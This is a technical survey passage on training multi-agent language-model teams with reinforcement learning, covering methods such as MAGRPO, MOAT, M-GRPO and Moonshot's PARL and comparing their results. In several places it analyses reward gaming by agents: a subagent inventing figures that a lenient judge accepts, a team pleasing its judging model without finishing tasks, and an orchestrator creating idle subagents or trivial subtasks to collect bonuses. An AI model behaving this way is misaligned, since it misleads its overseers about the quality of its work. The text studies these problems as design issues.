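*LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAGRPO, which compares the team's joint responses. Two agents with separate weights receive separate prompts and write at the same time, without seeing each other's work. In a one-turn task, each agent's prompt is the same in every attempt, so its responses are comparable, although variation in the partner's contribution adds noise. With more turns, the agents' histories diverge between attempts, so each agent's prompts differ and its responses are no longer directly comparable.

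For attempt g at turn t, MAGRPO's advantage is

A_t(g) = R_t(g) − mean(R_t(1), ..., R_t(G))

where R_t(g) is the team's total reward from turn t onwards. Both agents use this number to update their own weights. MAGRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, the clipping and the drift penalty. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies the result as the decentralized policy gradient of Peshkin and colleagues, with a group average as the baseline. Their warning about settling at inferior equilibria therefore applies to it too.

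In the programming experiments, one agent wrote a helper function and the other wrote the main function. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an untrained pair of 3-billion-parameter models had a test pass rate of 42.5%. Training raised it to 61.6%, below the 64.8% of a single untrained 7-billion-parameter model. A version with a second turn, in which the agents received error reports, reached 68.4%. The cooperation score rose more, from 22.7% to 83.4% with one turn, but training directly rewarded cooperation with a bonus for using the helper function properly.

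Some HumanEval problems, such as measuring the length of a string, cannot sensibly be split between two agents, so Liu and colleagues built a set of problems that can be. On these, their pair of agents reached 71.2% with one turn and 75% with two, compared with 66.7% for a single 7-billion-parameter model that was also fine-tuned. This is better evidence for teamwork than their writing experiments, where the reward combined text length, shared vocabulary and the number of transition words. A pair of agents can score well on those measures even if the writing is poor.

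AT-GRPO, the method in *Stronger-MAS*, compares responses to the same prompt by branching at every step. On each turn, an agent writes several candidate responses. Software scores them, computes their advantages within that group, and continues the attempt with the best one. MALT had also compared responses to the same prompt, but it followed every branch. If two agents each take four turns and write four candidates per turn, AT-GRPO generates 32 responses, while a full tree with the same number of steps would have 65,536 at its last step.

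Continuing with the best of four candidates requires a score for each one as soon as the agent writes it. In the programming tasks, a coder's score is the share of prepared tests its program passes, and a tester's score depends on whether a known correct program passes the tests the tester wrote. Few such scores exist for early steps in a long investigation. Choosing the best candidate also makes training attempts go better than real ones, in which the agent writes only one response.

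Results were strong where such scores were available. On Plan-Path, a team of two 1.7-billion-parameter models with separate weights improved from 10% to 97%. One agent had learned to write programs that search for a route, while the other checked the output and corrected the final list of moves. When the researchers swapped the two models' roles, the score fell from 96% to 6%. The 8-billion-parameter models improved less on programming, rising from 28% to 33.1% on LiveCodeBench and barely changing on CodeContests.

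*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes M-GRPO, a training method for a team in which an orchestrator can call a subagent any number of times. M-GRPO keeps a separate comparison group for each role. The orchestrator's eight attempts at a question form one group, and the subagent's records form another. Because the number of calls varies, the software adjusts the subagent's records to eight per attempt, copying random ones when there are too few and dropping some when there are too many.

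M-GRPO scores main agents and subagents in separate groups, but it does not group subagent records by prompt. The 64 subagent records for a question cover different subtasks, so a subagent given a hard subtask is compared with one given an easy subtask. A record from an attempt with two subagent calls also counts, on average, four times as much as a record from an attempt with eight.

The orchestrator and subagent had separate weights and trained on separate groups of servers, which exchanged rewards through a shared database. This was possible because a reward is only a number, so each group of servers can compute the derivatives for its own model without the other's.

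In MATPO, Mo and colleagues instead used a single model as both planner and worker. In the policy gradient they derived, the team's reward applies to both the planner's and the workers' actions, so complete rollouts can be compared with one another. All the rollouts in a group start from the same question, though workers in different rollouts may receive different subtasks.

Hong and colleagues object that a shared model limits how far roles can specialize. The evidence in *Stronger-MAS* is mixed. With 1.7-billion-parameter models, separate weights averaged about 2.4 points higher than shared weights on three programming benchmarks, where writing code and writing tests are fairly distinct skills. On OlympiadBench's mathematics problems, shared weights scored 39.6% and separate weights 35.2%. Both roles in that team had to reason about mathematics, so each could benefit from the other's training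 data.

### Training two agents in turns

A different approach trains only one agent at a time. *Bridging the Capability Gap* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a planning agent, which divides a task into subgoals, and a grounding agent, which turns the subgoals into tool calls such as a calculation or a click on a web page. After initial supervised training, the paper's method, MOAT, alternates between training the planning agent and training the grounding agent.

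The planner first writes 15 different lists of subgoals for a task. The software then uses perplexity to measure how well each list prepares the grounding agent to produce the correct tool calls. Perplexity is 1 if the agent gives every correct token a probability of 1, and 2 if it gives each one a probability of one half. DPO trains the planner to prefer the list with the lowest perplexity over the list with the highest. Then the grounding agent writes tool calls for the planner's lists. A stronger model with 32 billion parameters checks the calls against a reference solution and corrects the mistakes, and the grounding agent learns from the corrected calls.

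MOAT comes close to joint training, but neither agent learns directly from the team's success rate. On average, it beat a team of separately trained agents by 2.5 to 3.1 points on the kinds of task used in training, and by 1.3 to 4.4 points on new ones. The paper's headline figures, 3.1 and 4.4 points, both come from one model, Mistral-7B.

Zhu and colleagues support the method with two lemmas:

- Optimizing the planner while the grounding agent stays fixed never lowers the team's expected reward.
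- Optimizing the grounding agent while the planner stays fixed never lowers it either.

The expected reward has an upper limit, so a sequence of scores that never falls must converge.

Both lemmas hold for an ideal procedure that finds the best behavior for one agent given the other, because an agent can always keep its old behavior. MOAT's actual updates don't follow that procedure. For the planner, the proof assumes that lower perplexity means higher reward, which isn't always true. Suppose the correct tool call has ten tokens, and the grounding agent always writes the token it considers most probable. Given one list of subgoals, it assigns each correct token a probability of 0.6, so it writes the correct call, whose perplexity is about 1.67. Given a second list, it assigns 0.99 to nine of the correct tokens, but for the remaining token it assigns 0.3 to the correct digit and 0.7 to a wrong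 one. The correct call's perplexity is now only about 1.14, but the agent writes the wrong call. MOAT would train the planner to prefer the second list.

The proof also assumes that DPO never reduces expected reward, but DPO learns from a finite sample of preferences and can make the planner worse on tasks outside it. For the grounding agent, the proof assumes that a better fit to the training examples brings a higher reward. Zhu and colleagues' experiments include exceptions. Their separately trained comparison team sometimes got worse at a simulated shopping task as supervised training continued, because it overfitted. MOAT averaged 45.8 on two web tests when they removed the model that corrects mistakes, and 46.2 when they skipped the grounding agent's stage. The difference is small, but it suggests that training on uncorrected examples did more harm than good.

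Even with perfect updates, alternating training could leave the team below its best possible score. If the planner in the first section's example began by writing long briefs and the worker began by reading them literally, the team would score 0.8 in every round, although it could reach 0.9 if both agents changed together. A constant score of 0.8 still satisfies both lemmas. Zhu and colleagues found that a third round of MOAT added little and suggested that the agents had reached an equilibrium, which might not be the best one available.

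### Credit for a success someone else caused

All these methods require estimating how much each agent contributed to a result. Suppose a planner asks a worker for a company's revenue and uses the figure in a calculation. If the worker looks the figure up, the team answers correctly 70% of the time, because the planner sometimes miscalculates. If the worker makes the figure up, the team still answers correctly 50% of the time, because the planner often notices and finds the right figure itself.

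If the worker looks the figure up half the time and makes it up the other half, the team's average score is 0.6. Without the division by the standard deviation, a success has an advantage of about +0.4 and a failure about −0.6. Half of the made-up figures therefore get +0.4 because the planner rescued the attempt, while 30% of the properly researched ones get −0.6 because the planner made a mistake. Looking the figure up still has the higher average advantage, at +0.1 against −0.1. But it takes about 46 attempts of each kind, or more than 11 groups of eight, before the difference in success rates is twice its standard error, and that covers only one habit of one agent.

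A more direct approach is to vary only the worker's contribution. The software can stop an attempt just after the planner's request, insert a researched figure in some continuations and a made-up one in others, and compare how often the team succeeds. MALT's tree estimates something similar by averaging over later steps. The direct approach requires many extra continuations for every decision examined.

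M-GRPO uses a less compute-intensive solution, giving the subagent its own score. The reward consists of 0.1 for a valid format, 0.4 for a correct answer from the team, and up to 0.5 from a language model that judges the subagent's work. If the judge can tell good research from bad, a subagent that finds the right figure in a failed attempt earns 0.6, while one that makes up a figure in a successful attempt earns 0.5. But if the judge accepts the made-up figure, the second subagent earns the full 1.0. Hong and colleagues call the balance between the team and judge weights crucial, because too much weight on the team's result makes learning noisy, while too much on local quality rewards work that does not help the team.

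### Partners that change as they learn

The value of the worker's behavior also depends on what the planner has learned. Early in training, the planner may accept any figure it receives. If the team then succeeds only 10% of the time with a made-up figure, looking the figure up adds 60 percentage points to the success rate. Once the planner learns to check, the advantage falls to 20 points, and attempts recorded earlier greatly overstate how much looking figures up now helps the team. This problem is called non-stationarity: each agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents are part of it. If the planner eventually caught every made-up figure and the success rates became equal, the team reward would give the worker no reason to look anything up.

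Liu and colleagues point out that agents learning independently from their own rewards are not guaranteed to converge. A shared reward reduces this problem, because Peshkin and colleagues' result implies that agents updating simultaneously on it are equivalent to a single learner optimizing one objective. If the gradients are accurate and the steps small, the agents' updates do not undermine one another. The result no longer applies when agents receive separate scores, as they do in AT-GRPO and M-GRPO. Separate scores make credit assignment easier, but they also give the agents different goals, so one agent's improvement can reduce another's reward.

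Researchers limit how outdated the training data becomes. An early version of M-GRPO trained on attempts from older versions of the agents, and it learned less well than the final version, which keeps the two agents' data more closely synchronized. MOAT keeps one agent fixed while the other learns. *DecArena* (2026), a test of large decentralized teams, collects new attempts in each of 20 training rounds and penalizes the model for changing too much from its starting point.

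### Results and scale by late 2026

The gains in this table are not comparable with one another, because the methods use different tasks and baselines.

| Method | Models | Agents | Weights | Tasks | Result against a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MALT (Motwani and colleagues) | 8B | 3 | separate | mathematics, common-sense questions | MATH: 57.25%, against 53.5% for the untrained team, both with voting |
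| MAPoRL (Park and colleagues) | 3B to 8B | several | separate | discussion of questions with checkable answers | GSM8K: 81%, against 65% for one untrained model |
| MAGRPO (Liu and colleagues) | 1.7B and 3B | 2 | separate | short texts, Python functions | HumanEval: 61.6%, against 42.5% for the untrained pair |
| MOAT (Zhu and colleagues) | 7B and 14B | 2 | separate | mathematics, questions, web tasks | 1.3 to 4.4 points above separately trained agents |
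| AT-GRPO (*Stronger-MAS*) | 1.7B and 8B | 2, up to 7 in one test | shared or separate | puzzles, programming, mathematics | LiveCodeBench: 33.1%, against 28% for the untrained 8B team |
| M-GRPO (Hong and colleagues) | 30B | 2 | separate | web research | training curves above those of a single trained agent |

Several of these comparisons mix the effect of training with the effect of using a team. In *Stronger-MAS*, an untrained 8-billion-parameter team scored 71% on Plan-Path, while a trained single agent scored 47%. Experiments that train only some of the roles, covered in the next section, separate the two effects better.

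Zhang's survey of work up to May 2026 includes 48 works that attach a reward or other training signal to some part of a team. Of these, 23 attach it to each agent, 10 to each role, and two to each message. Only one of those two estimates how the result would have changed if a message had been different. The survey found no method that explicitly trains the decision to stop working. Zhang selected the works by hand, so these counts do not measure the whole field, but the scarcity of message-level methods is consistent with how much computation it takes to test each contribution separately.

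Researchers have kept using plain GRPO despite its problems. *MAS-OPD* (2026) includes it as a baseline to test whether single-agent training works for a team without changes. In November 2026, *DecArena* still applied GRPO to groups of eight complete team attempts, making the decisions in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely.

Hong and colleagues trained the largest models in the table, two copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, on a total of 64 Nvidia H800 processors. Each copy has 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. *Stronger-MAS* tested the largest teams in the table, with up to seven agents, using an 8-billion-parameter model. The base model behind Moonshot's K2.5 has about 35 times as many parameters as each of Hong and colleagues' agents, and at that scale Moonshot chose to train only the orchestrator.

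## Does training the whole team beat training part of it?

When a trained team beats an untrained one, the lead may come from training just one role, or from the extra tokens that several agents use. An experiment can test the first possibility by keeping the team and tasks the same and varying which roles learn. It can test the second by giving an untrained team or a single agent as much computation as the trained team. In tests of both kinds on small models, training only the planner worked best for browsing websites, while training every agent on the team's score worked best for pooling private information.

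### Training the planner, the actor or both

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Planner Matters!*, built a team that carries out tasks on live websites, such as finding a surge protector on Amazon that meets certain constraints. At each step, the planner looks at a screenshot and writes a plan and the next subgoal. The actor turns the subgoal into an action, such as clicking or typing. A memory manager supplies notes from earlier successful attempts. The planner ran on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model that can read images.

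The team practiced on 320 tasks from four websites. A larger model scored each complete attempt as 1, 3 or 5, based on whether the team had finished the task, reasoned coherently and avoided wasted steps. GRPO, the algorithm described in the previous section, then updated the weights. Wu and colleagues ran this training in three ways with the same settings:

| Website | Only the planner learns | Only the actor learns | Both learn, with shared weights |
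|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 68.3% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| Google Maps | 58.5% | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| Coursera | 38.1% | 31.0% | 42.9% |
| Allrecipes | 28.9% | 22.2% | 13.3% |

Training the planner alone beat joint training on two sites, tied on one and lost on one. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 41, 41, 42 and 45 tasks, which would mean the team with the trained planner completed 81 of 169 tasks, the jointly trained team 68, and the team with the trained actor 67. If the first two results came from independent samples, the 13-task gap would be about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Wu and colleagues give only one result for each strategy, so it is also unclear how much the scores would change if the training were repeated.

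Another weakness is that the same model supplied the training reward and judged these test results. A team that learned to get high scores from it without finishing the task would look successful in both training and testing. In a check of 100 attempts, the model's score exactly matched the majority of three human raters 88.3% of the time.

Wu and colleagues attribute the poor result of joint training to role confusion. One set of weights had to learn both to reason about a long plan and to carry out precise actions, and the two objectives competed. The first section describes this conflict between roles' partial derivatives. They think training only the actor did little because an actor that accurately follows a bad plan still fails.

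Role confusion is a plausible explanation, but the experiment changed two things at once. In the jointly trained team, the actor learned, and the planner also had to share its weights with the actor. Either change could have lowered the scores. Giving the planner and actor separate weights and training them in turns would help separate the two effects. Wu and colleagues describe this design, but they expected it to roughly double the resources needed for training and did not have the computing power to try it. MOAT, described in the previous section, alternates between two models in a similar way, but it uses other tasks and models, so its results cannot show which change lowered the scores here.

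Wu and colleagues also trained the same model to do the whole job alone, using the same tasks and settings. The trained single agent completed 26.1% of tasks, averaged over nine groups that included some from websites not used in training. An untrained team completed 27.4%, and a team with a trained planner completed 35.1%. Dividing the work helped about as much as training did, and combining the two helped more. However, the team calls a model three times at every step, so the computation was not equal.

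### Four agents with a number each

*Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), from Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing open models, describes an experiment in training agents to communicate. Each of four agents starts with only a whole number from 1 to 99 and its teammates' names. The agents exchange messages, and the team succeeds if any of them submits all four numbers in the right order. All four run on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Training rewards the team for success and penalizes it for the tokens it uses.

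According to *TRL* (2026), a summary of the results by the Japanese site oaoage, the team's success rate averaged 6.6% over the first five of 75 training updates and 82.3% over the last five. Tokens used per attempt fell 37.4%, from about 13,000 to about 8,000. The trained model also solved 26 of 32 problems kept out of training. A rerun using Hugging Face's TRL software scored 60.9% on such problems after 50 updates.

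An untrained team reached 37.5% when it had eight tries at each problem and the best one was selected. It used about 103,000 tokens per problem, 13 times as many as the trained team. Chance would produce roughly the same score, since if each try succeeds 6.6% of the time, at least one of eight independent tries will succeed 42% of the time. Matching the trained team would take about 25 tries and 330,000 tokens per problem, or more if some problems are harder than others.

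These figures compare joint training with no training, so they don't show which part of the training mattered. The task comes from an earlier paper, *s³* by Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), as 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out. Jha, Faria and colleagues also trained four agents with Qwen3-0.6B, but for 200 updates, and compared their method with two alternatives. Their method raised success on new problems from 1.6% to 93%. When the model instead learned to imitate its own successful teams, it reached 35%.

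In the other alternative, the agents trained together and could send messages, but each earned a reward only if its own list was correct. This version reached 13%. The agents increasingly read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually stopped sending anything. An agent's own number is useful only to its teammates, so under individual rewards the agent has no reason to send it. But if every agent waits for the others, none can complete a list. With a team reward, sending a number earns an agent reward whenever it helps any teammate succeed. By the end of training with that reward, every agent broadcast its number exactly once in about 80% of teams.

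### Why pooling information favors joint training

In a simple model of the task by Jha and colleagues, q is the probability that a teammate's number is sent to a particular agent, read and recorded correctly. If the messages are independent, that agent gets all the other numbers in a team of N with probability q^(N−1). With four agents, this probability is 12.5% when q is 0.5 and 94% when q is 0.98.

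Training only one agent makes it hard to succeed, because the teammates' chances of sending their numbers multiply. If three frozen teammates each send their number half the time, an agent that reads and sorts perfectly will still have a complete list only 12.5% of the time. The trained agent might learn to ask its teammates for their numbers, which could work well if they answered reliably. Jha and colleagues did not test training only one agent, so their experiment shows that the team reward mattered but not that every agent had to learn from it.

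The task also suits shared weights because all four agents have the same job. An update that makes one better at sending its number makes the others better too. Wu and colleagues' planner and actor had different jobs, so they lacked this advantage. That could explain part of the difference between the two results, although the experiments also used different models, tasks and scoring methods.

### A maze that one agent could solve

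Many tasks given to agent teams don't require communication in this way, because one agent could find the answer alone. Jha and colleagues tested whether a trained team finds the answer more often than several agents working separately. They used a branching maze of 391 rooms, where one of the 27 outermost rooms is the exit. The group succeeds if any agent reaches it. Each agent explores its own copy of the maze and can generate up to 8,192 tokens, which is usually too few to search the whole maze.

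The agents ran on Qwen3-1.7B. The team agents first learned from demonstrations in which explorers told one another which branches they were taking and which were empty. The solo agents learned from matching demonstrations without messages. Both kinds then trained with reinforcement learning, using the same number of individual attempts per update. In the tests, four team agents competed against four agents trained alone, with the same token limit for each agent.

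| Training | Success before reinforcement learning | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Team with messages and a team reward | 84.9% | 89.6% |
| Team with messages and individual rewards | 84.9% | 90.6% |
| Team without messages, with a team reward | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Four agents trained alone | 81.8% | 80.2% |

The team with messages and a team reward beat the four independent agents by 9.4 percentage points. About a third of this lead came from the demonstrations, before reinforcement learning. The difference is statistically significant on its own but not after correcting for multiple comparisons.

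Messages helped because all the agents see a room's doors in the same order, so agents that cannot talk tend to choose the same first door. As a result, they do much worse when the exit is behind the third. The trained teams claimed different branches and did about equally well wherever the exit was. The low score of the team without messages probably exaggerates the value of messages, because that team started from demonstrations meant for agents that communicate.

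The team reward made no detectable difference here, even though under individual rewards only the first agent to reach the exit earned anything. Jha and colleagues explain that teammates' reports help each agent find the exit itself. The demonstrations may also have mattered, because they taught the agents to send reports before any reward could discourage reporting. In the number task, where individual rewards failed, the agents started without demonstrations.

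Without the demonstrations, joint training had no advantage in the maze either. The jointly trained team reached 13.5%, and four agents trained alone reached 15.1%. The base model rarely found the exit, so training had little success to reinforce.

### How the advantage changes with team size

Jha and colleagues then tested the same models in groups of one to 16, without further training. In the maze, the team's lead over an equal number of agents trained alone rose and then disappeared:

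| Number of agents | Lead of the jointly trained team, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | −8.3 |
| 2 | +4.7 |
| 4 | +9.4 |
| 6 | +7.3 |
| 8 | +0.5 |
| 12 | −1.6 |
| 16 | 0.0 |

Agents trained as a team did worse when working by themselves than agents trained alone. With eight or more agents, the test was too easy to reveal much about teamwork. Near the end of training, an agent trained alone found the exit about 39% of the time. Eight independent agents with that success rate would find it about 98% of the time, so a team could do almost no better. A maze that 16 independent agents fail to solve would be a better test of large teams. The results do support the idea that communication can replace some extra agents. Four agents that communicated did nearly as well as six trained alone, and six that communicated did nearly as well as eight trained alone.

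In the number task, larger teams face a harder problem because every member holds a number that the others need. If 98% of messages get through, an agent has a 94% chance of receiving all the others' numbers in a team of four but only a 74% chance in a team of 16. At 90% reliability, the chances are 73% and 21%. The jointly trained teams clearly outperformed both alternatives at up to 12 agents, three times their training size, but all the methods struggled at 16. Training in larger teams might help, although credit assignment would get harder because, as Jha and colleagues note, each agent's actions account for a smaller share of a large team's result.

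All of these results come from two artificial tasks and one training run per condition.

### Comparisons with a strong single agent

A strong single agent with a larger token budget is harder to beat than a group of small models. Avalon-M1, the jointly trained team of a chief executive and specialists described in the first section, runs on a model with 120 billion parameters. According to Jha and colleagues, a single agent recovered about three fifths of the team's gain when it used extended thinking to spend as many tokens as the team. But Avalon-M1's developers had not trained a single agent on the same tasks, so some of the remaining two fifths may come from practice on those tasks rather than from working as a team.

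Teams can beat a single agent that uses the same amount of computation. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026), teams used only 15 mathematics problems and 25 graduate-level questions to learn strategies for assigning roles and sharing information. Across five mathematics and physics tests, they averaged 66.7%, against 58.7% for their strongest member given the same computation. Always picking the best of the members' independent answers would have scored 59.0%, so the teams must have found some solutions that no member had reached alone. Across eight tests, the gain was closely related to whether a team could tell correct reasoning from incorrect once it appeared.

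Giving agents access to one another is not enough to make them perform better. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) let three language models copy useful skills from their peers while each pursued its own reward. One token budget covered their own searches, learning from others and acting. All three earned less reward per token than models that learned alone, because they explored too narrowly or ran out of tokens before acting.

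### From small models to frontier models

For small models, the case for joint training is strongest when agents must help one another without being rewarded individually for it. The case is weaker when one model has to play quite different roles. Training only the planner has worked better so far in that setting, but nobody has run the comparison on the same tasks with separate weights for each role. On tasks that one agent can solve, the gain from joint training may be modest and may depend on starting with good demonstrations.

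These findings may not carry over to stronger models. Wu and colleagues trained the planner in teams built on three different base models, and the gain in the average score shrank as the starting score rose:

| Base model | Untrained team | Team with a trained planner | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 12.4% | 24.0% | 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.4% | 35.1% | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.2% | 35.8% | 0.6 |

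The same kind of training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score as a single agent from 21.9% to 30.3%, so the model could still learn. Its team improved on three of the four websites used in training and got worse on four of the five other groups of tasks. A newer model may already plan well enough when it has a separate planning role, so that further training mostly fits it to particular websites. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and none of these teams was jointly trained, so the gain from joint training could shrink more slowly or not at all.

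The small model had a lot of room to improve on the number task. The prompt included an example message and instructions to share numbers, read teammates' messages and keep track of who had sent what. The agents only had to learn to follow these instructions reliably, and a frontier model could probably do much of that without special training. A large gain for a model with 0.6 billion parameters is therefore weak evidence of a large gain for a model that already does the task well.

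A frontier comparison would also need a baseline team that is well organized but not trained together. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested different ways of organizing GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, on 23 of the hardest problems in a mathematics test. Independent agents solved 35% of the problems, and a team of four solved 57%. A team that worked in phases, first exploring different lines of reasoning and then checking each promising answer as a group, solved 78%. Joint training could look very effective compared with independent agents but add little to the team that worked in phases.

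There is also reason to expect joint training to matter more at the frontier, because stronger models still have trouble working as equals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear response, but struggle as long-lived peers without a hierarchy. The number task involves a very simple form of this peer relationship.

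Frontier teams can also be far larger than any in these experiments. According to Zhang, Moonshot has reported up to 300 subagents and 4,000 coordinated steps for K2.6, the successor to K2.5. Small habits that are harmless among four agents could waste a lot of work among 300, so training them away would be more valuable. But each attempt to train a team that size would also cost far more. OpenAI's results for teams of 4 and 16 agents, discussed in a later section, come from much stronger models than these experiments used. To test the question directly, a lab could build two teams from the same frontier model, train only the orchestrator in one and every role in the other, and give both the same tasks and number of tokens.

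## Early 2026: Moonshot trains the coordinator and freezes the workers

Moonshot released K2.5 on 27 January 2026 along with Agent Swarm, a mode in which the model can direct up to 100 subagents. Moonshot trained the orchestrator on the team's results and froze the subagents' weights. The help page *Agent Swarm Capabilities* traces the idea to a Moonshot employee who, in June 2025, was writing code to make Kimi, the company's assistant, collect stock market information every day. At the hundredth line of if-else rules, she realized she was building a multi-agent system by hand. If a model could already use tools and work through long tasks, perhaps it could also learn when to split up the work and how to delegate it.

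### One training attempt, step by step

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, calls the method parallel-agent reinforcement learning, or PARL. A training attempt runs roughly like this:

1. The orchestrator receives a task, ordinary tools such as web search, and two special tools. One creates a subagent with a name and a system prompt, the standing instructions that define its role. The other sends a task to a subagent.
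2. The orchestrator either works on the task itself or delegates parts of it. It can start several subagents at once.
3. Each subagent works in its own context and sends back a single message.
4. The orchestrator reads the messages, then starts more subagents, does further work itself or gives an answer.
5. Software scores the attempt, compares the score with the average for other attempts at the same task, and updates the orchestrator's weights.

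The subagents run on checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through its training. To save computation, Moonshot first trained the orchestrator with small subagents and then moved to larger ones. The training update covers only the text the orchestrator wrote. K2.5's orchestrator has less choice than *SwarmBench*'s definition of a swarm allows. Its tool for creating subagents has no setting for the underlying model, so the specialists it creates differ only in their instructions.

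Moonshot restricts the updates more tightly than GRPO does. K2.5's rule drops a token from the update whenever its probability has moved too far in either direction from what it was when the model wrote it. GRPO, by contrast, would still push up the probability of a token from a successful attempt if that probability had since fallen sharply. Moonshot found its own rule essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls.

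Moonshot encouraged the orchestrator to work in parallel by creating tasks that one agent would struggle to finish within its step limit. The training prompts never include an instruction to do so. Some tasks require searching many independent sources, and others require following several lines of reasoning and combining them late in the task. Moonshot also added tasks based on real work, such as analyzing long documents and downloading many files.

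### Rewarding delegation before it pays off

An orchestrator that has never delegated will probably do it badly at first. If working alone scores better, training makes delegation rarer, and the orchestrator never gets enough practice to improve. Moonshot calls this serial collapse. Its reward includes two temporary bonuses to prevent it:

r = λ1 · r_parallel + λ2 · r_finish + r_perf

The main term, r_perf, scores the quality of the team's result. The first bonus, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. With this bonus alone, the orchestrator could raise its reward by creating dozens of subagents with nothing useful to do, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The second bonus, r_finish, therefore rewards the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete. The coefficients λ1 and λ2 set the size of the bonuses, and Moonshot gradually lowers both to zero during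 training.

Moonshot has not published the coefficients or the formulas for the bonuses, but invented numbers can show how they work. Let λ1 be 0.2 and λ2 be 0.3, and let r_parallel be 1 whenever the orchestrator creates subagents. Early in training, the average rewards might be:

| Strategy | Success rate | Subtasks finished | Result only | With r_parallel | With both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
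| Work alone | 60% | none | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Create idle subagents and work alone | 60% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Divide the work, clumsily | 50% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.97 |

Only the full reward favors dividing the work. If practice then raises the success rate of dividing the work to 75%, it beats working alone even without a bonus. If the bonuses end while that rate is still below 60%, the orchestrator will drift back to working alone.

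An orchestrator can also exploit the second bonus by handing out subtasks so easy that they always succeed, which raises its completion rate. Both bonuses disappear by the end of training, so this habit then earns nothing extra.

### Critical steps

Moonshot also needed a measure of delay that would favor useful parallel work. It divides an attempt into stages. In each stage the orchestrator acts, usually for one step, and may start a group of subagents that run at the same time. The stage lasts as long as its slowest subagent:

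critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

Suppose the orchestrator starts three subagents, which take 8, 12 and 30 steps. This stage counts as 1 + 30 = 31 critical steps. The orchestrator then starts two more subagents to check the findings, and they take 5 and 7 steps, which adds 1 + 7 = 8. Finally, it runs one calculation itself, which adds 1. The attempt has 40 critical steps, although the agents took 65 steps altogether.

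If the orchestrator had split the 30-step job into two jobs of 15, the first stage would have counted as 16 critical steps and the whole attempt as 25, but the total would still have been 65 steps. For an agent working alone, critical steps and total steps are the same, so a limit on critical steps encourages the orchestrator to delegate even after the bonuses are gone.

The measure doesn't always penalize fake parallel work, although Zhang writes that it does. If the orchestrator adds five pointless 10-step subagents to the first stage, the total number of steps rises to 115 but the count stays at 25, so the formula neither rewards nor penalizes the addition. The formula also counts slow and fast steps equally, and assumes there are enough processors to run every subagent at once.

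### How much of the gain comes from teamwork?

Moonshot compared Agent Swarm with a single K2.5 agent on three tests. The first was BrowseComp, the web-search test that Anthropic also used. The second, WideSearch, requires agents to collect large sets of facts. Its item-level F1 score combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of correct items that the agent found. Moonshot designed the third test itself, with tasks such as reading more than 100 documents or writing more than 100,000 words.

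| Test | Agent Swarm | K2.5 alone | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 78.4 | 60.6 | 17.8 |
| WideSearch | 79.0 | 72.7 | 6.3 |
| Moonshot's own test | 58.3 | 41.6 | 16.7 |

The BrowseComp gain shrinks to 3.5 points against a better single agent. In the comparison above, the single agent failed automatically whenever a task outgrew its context window of 256,000 tokens. When software instead cleared the agent's history each time it grew too long, the single agent scored 74.9. This crude fix eliminated about four fifths of the swarm's advantage. The remaining 3.5-point gap is based on one run of each system.

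Moonshot describes the swarm as a form of context management. Anthropic's Research feature already got the same benefit from separate context windows, without any disclosed training on the team's result. The same effect probably explains part of the WideSearch result, since the single agent had no context management there either.

None of these comparisons tests an orchestrator without PARL training on the same subagents, so they don't separate the benefit of training the orchestrator from the benefit of having a team. Moonshot's training curves do show accuracy and parallel work rising together, which is evidence that PARL improved the orchestrator on its training tasks. The single agent in the comparisons also had less computation. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take up to 15 steps and each subagent up to 100. Moonshot AI says a swarm task uses several times as many customer credits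 as an ordinary agent task.

The help page gives different BrowseComp scores, 15.9% for a single agent and 33.3% for the swarm, without explaining the test conditions. The technical report's figures are a better basis for judging the system because the report describes its test settings.

### When the swarm is 4.5 times faster

The maximum speed-up of 4.5 times comes from WideSearch. Moonshot measured how long each system needed to reach a given F1 score, relative to a fixed reference time. For a target of 30%, the single agent needed about 1.8 times the reference time and the swarm about 0.6, so the swarm was about 3 times faster. For a target of 70%, the single agent needed over 7 times the reference time and the swarm about 1.6, so the swarm was about 4.4 times faster. The maximum therefore applies to broad searches with a high target score.

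The speed-up of up to 4.5 times may also come from counting steps rather than timing runs. Moonshot AI's model announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, reports 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps and then says that this translates into up to 4.5 times less waiting. The reduction in waiting would be smaller if subagents had to queue for processors. The announcement also reports an 80% cut in running time in internal tests, a fivefold speed-up.

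Tasks with fewer independent parts offer less room for improvement. On BrowseComp, the agent team needed about 40% fewer critical steps than a single agent with context management, according to the help page. That would make the team about 1.7 times as fast if every step took equally long.

### Moonshot's reasons for freezing the subagents

Moonshot's first reason for freezing the subagents is ambiguous credit, the credit assignment problem described earlier. Training doesn't update frozen subagents, so the team's score can't reinforce the wrong behavior in any of them.

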